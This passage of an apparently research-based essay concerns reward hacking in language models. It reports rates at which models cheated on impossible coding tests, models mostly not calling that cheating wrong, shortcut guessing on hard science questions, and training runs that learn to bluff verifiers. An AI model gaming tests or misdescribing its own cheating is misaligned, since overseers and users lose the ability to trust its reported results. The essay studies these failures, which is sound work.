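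On one-off tasks based on SWE-bench's real software bugs, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. These are 2025 models, but the problem continues in newer ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on more recent cybersecurity tests. The institute, AISI, found that when asked about their attempted cheating, models described it as wrong less than half the time.

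Removing the honest solution does not always lead to gaming. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports that GPT-5-mini consistently gamed tests once a task became impossible, while Llama-4-Maverick rarely did.

When models could flag a task for human attention and end the attempt, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The tests still rewarded cheating in the same way, so verifier strength can't account for the drop.

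Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, which conflicts with the simplest version of the scarcity explanation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a difficult project may also require understanding a lot of code. Since no honest program could pass any of these tests, the difficulty of the original task could affect only how easily a model found a way to cheat. Scarce honest reward therefore matters most when a model can find an exploit.

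### Right answers to hard science questions

Difficulty has the opposite effect when a shortcut needs little understanding. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or checking candidates when the question called for a derivation. The rate of such shortcuts was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Shortcut answers made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model.

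These figures come from automatic judges, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. Ren and colleagues call the rates lower bounds because the judges found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts identified. But the same data imply that experts considered about a third of the flagged solutions legitimate. The missed shortcuts and false flags nearly cancel in the overall rate, so the rise with difficulty is more convincing than the figure for any one model.

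In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It calculated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there and found six that gave the right product. The researchers call this a shortcut because it replaced the number-theoretic derivation that the question was meant to test.

For someone who wants the factors, though, this is a complete solution, because every whole number has only one prime factorization and a matching product of primes proves the answer. It counts as gaming only if the task was to demonstrate a particular kind of reasoning. The example also shows why exploration matters for factoring. The word "consecutive" narrowed the search enough to make it easy. The same multiplication would check the factors if they were two unknown 300-digit primes, but it wouldn't help find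 them.

When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and let it decline to answer, its accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and it declined 27.3% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. As in *ImpossibleBench*, how often the model took shortcuts depended partly on whether it had an acceptable way to give up.

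### Whether exploration is the prior under another name

A model tries what it is already likely to write, so exploration may seem to be just another name for the prior. This objection works fairly well against the experiment with ten seeds, where the prior, the judge and the training method together gave each run some probability of collapsing, and chance determined which runs did. But accepting the objection changes the claim about the prior, which then sets the odds of collapse without deciding the outcome of any one run.

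The prior also describes only the start of training. Each update depends on responses sampled from the current model, so an early success changes what the model tries next. In the Datalog experiments, the same untrained model went on to bluff or stay honest under the same final reward, depending on what it had practiced first. A defender could call the model after that practice a new prior, but if the prior can be measured again at every step, the term no longer means what the model was like before optimization.

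Novelty search is even harder to explain by the prior. A search for novelty and a search for closeness to the goal can start from the same random networks in the same maze, so the starting networks can't explain why the novelty search gets out of the dead end more often. The two searches try different things because they select different robots as parents.

The claim about exploration can also become circular if the only evidence that a run reached the exploit first is that it gamed its verifier. Bottman and Oblomkov avoid this by calculating the odds from other runs, but their predictions are least certain where chance matters most. For the two Datalog runs that started at a ratio of 0.93, their model gave a 15% to 59% chance of staying honest. The two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, and then the one that eventually recovered became the less honest of the two.
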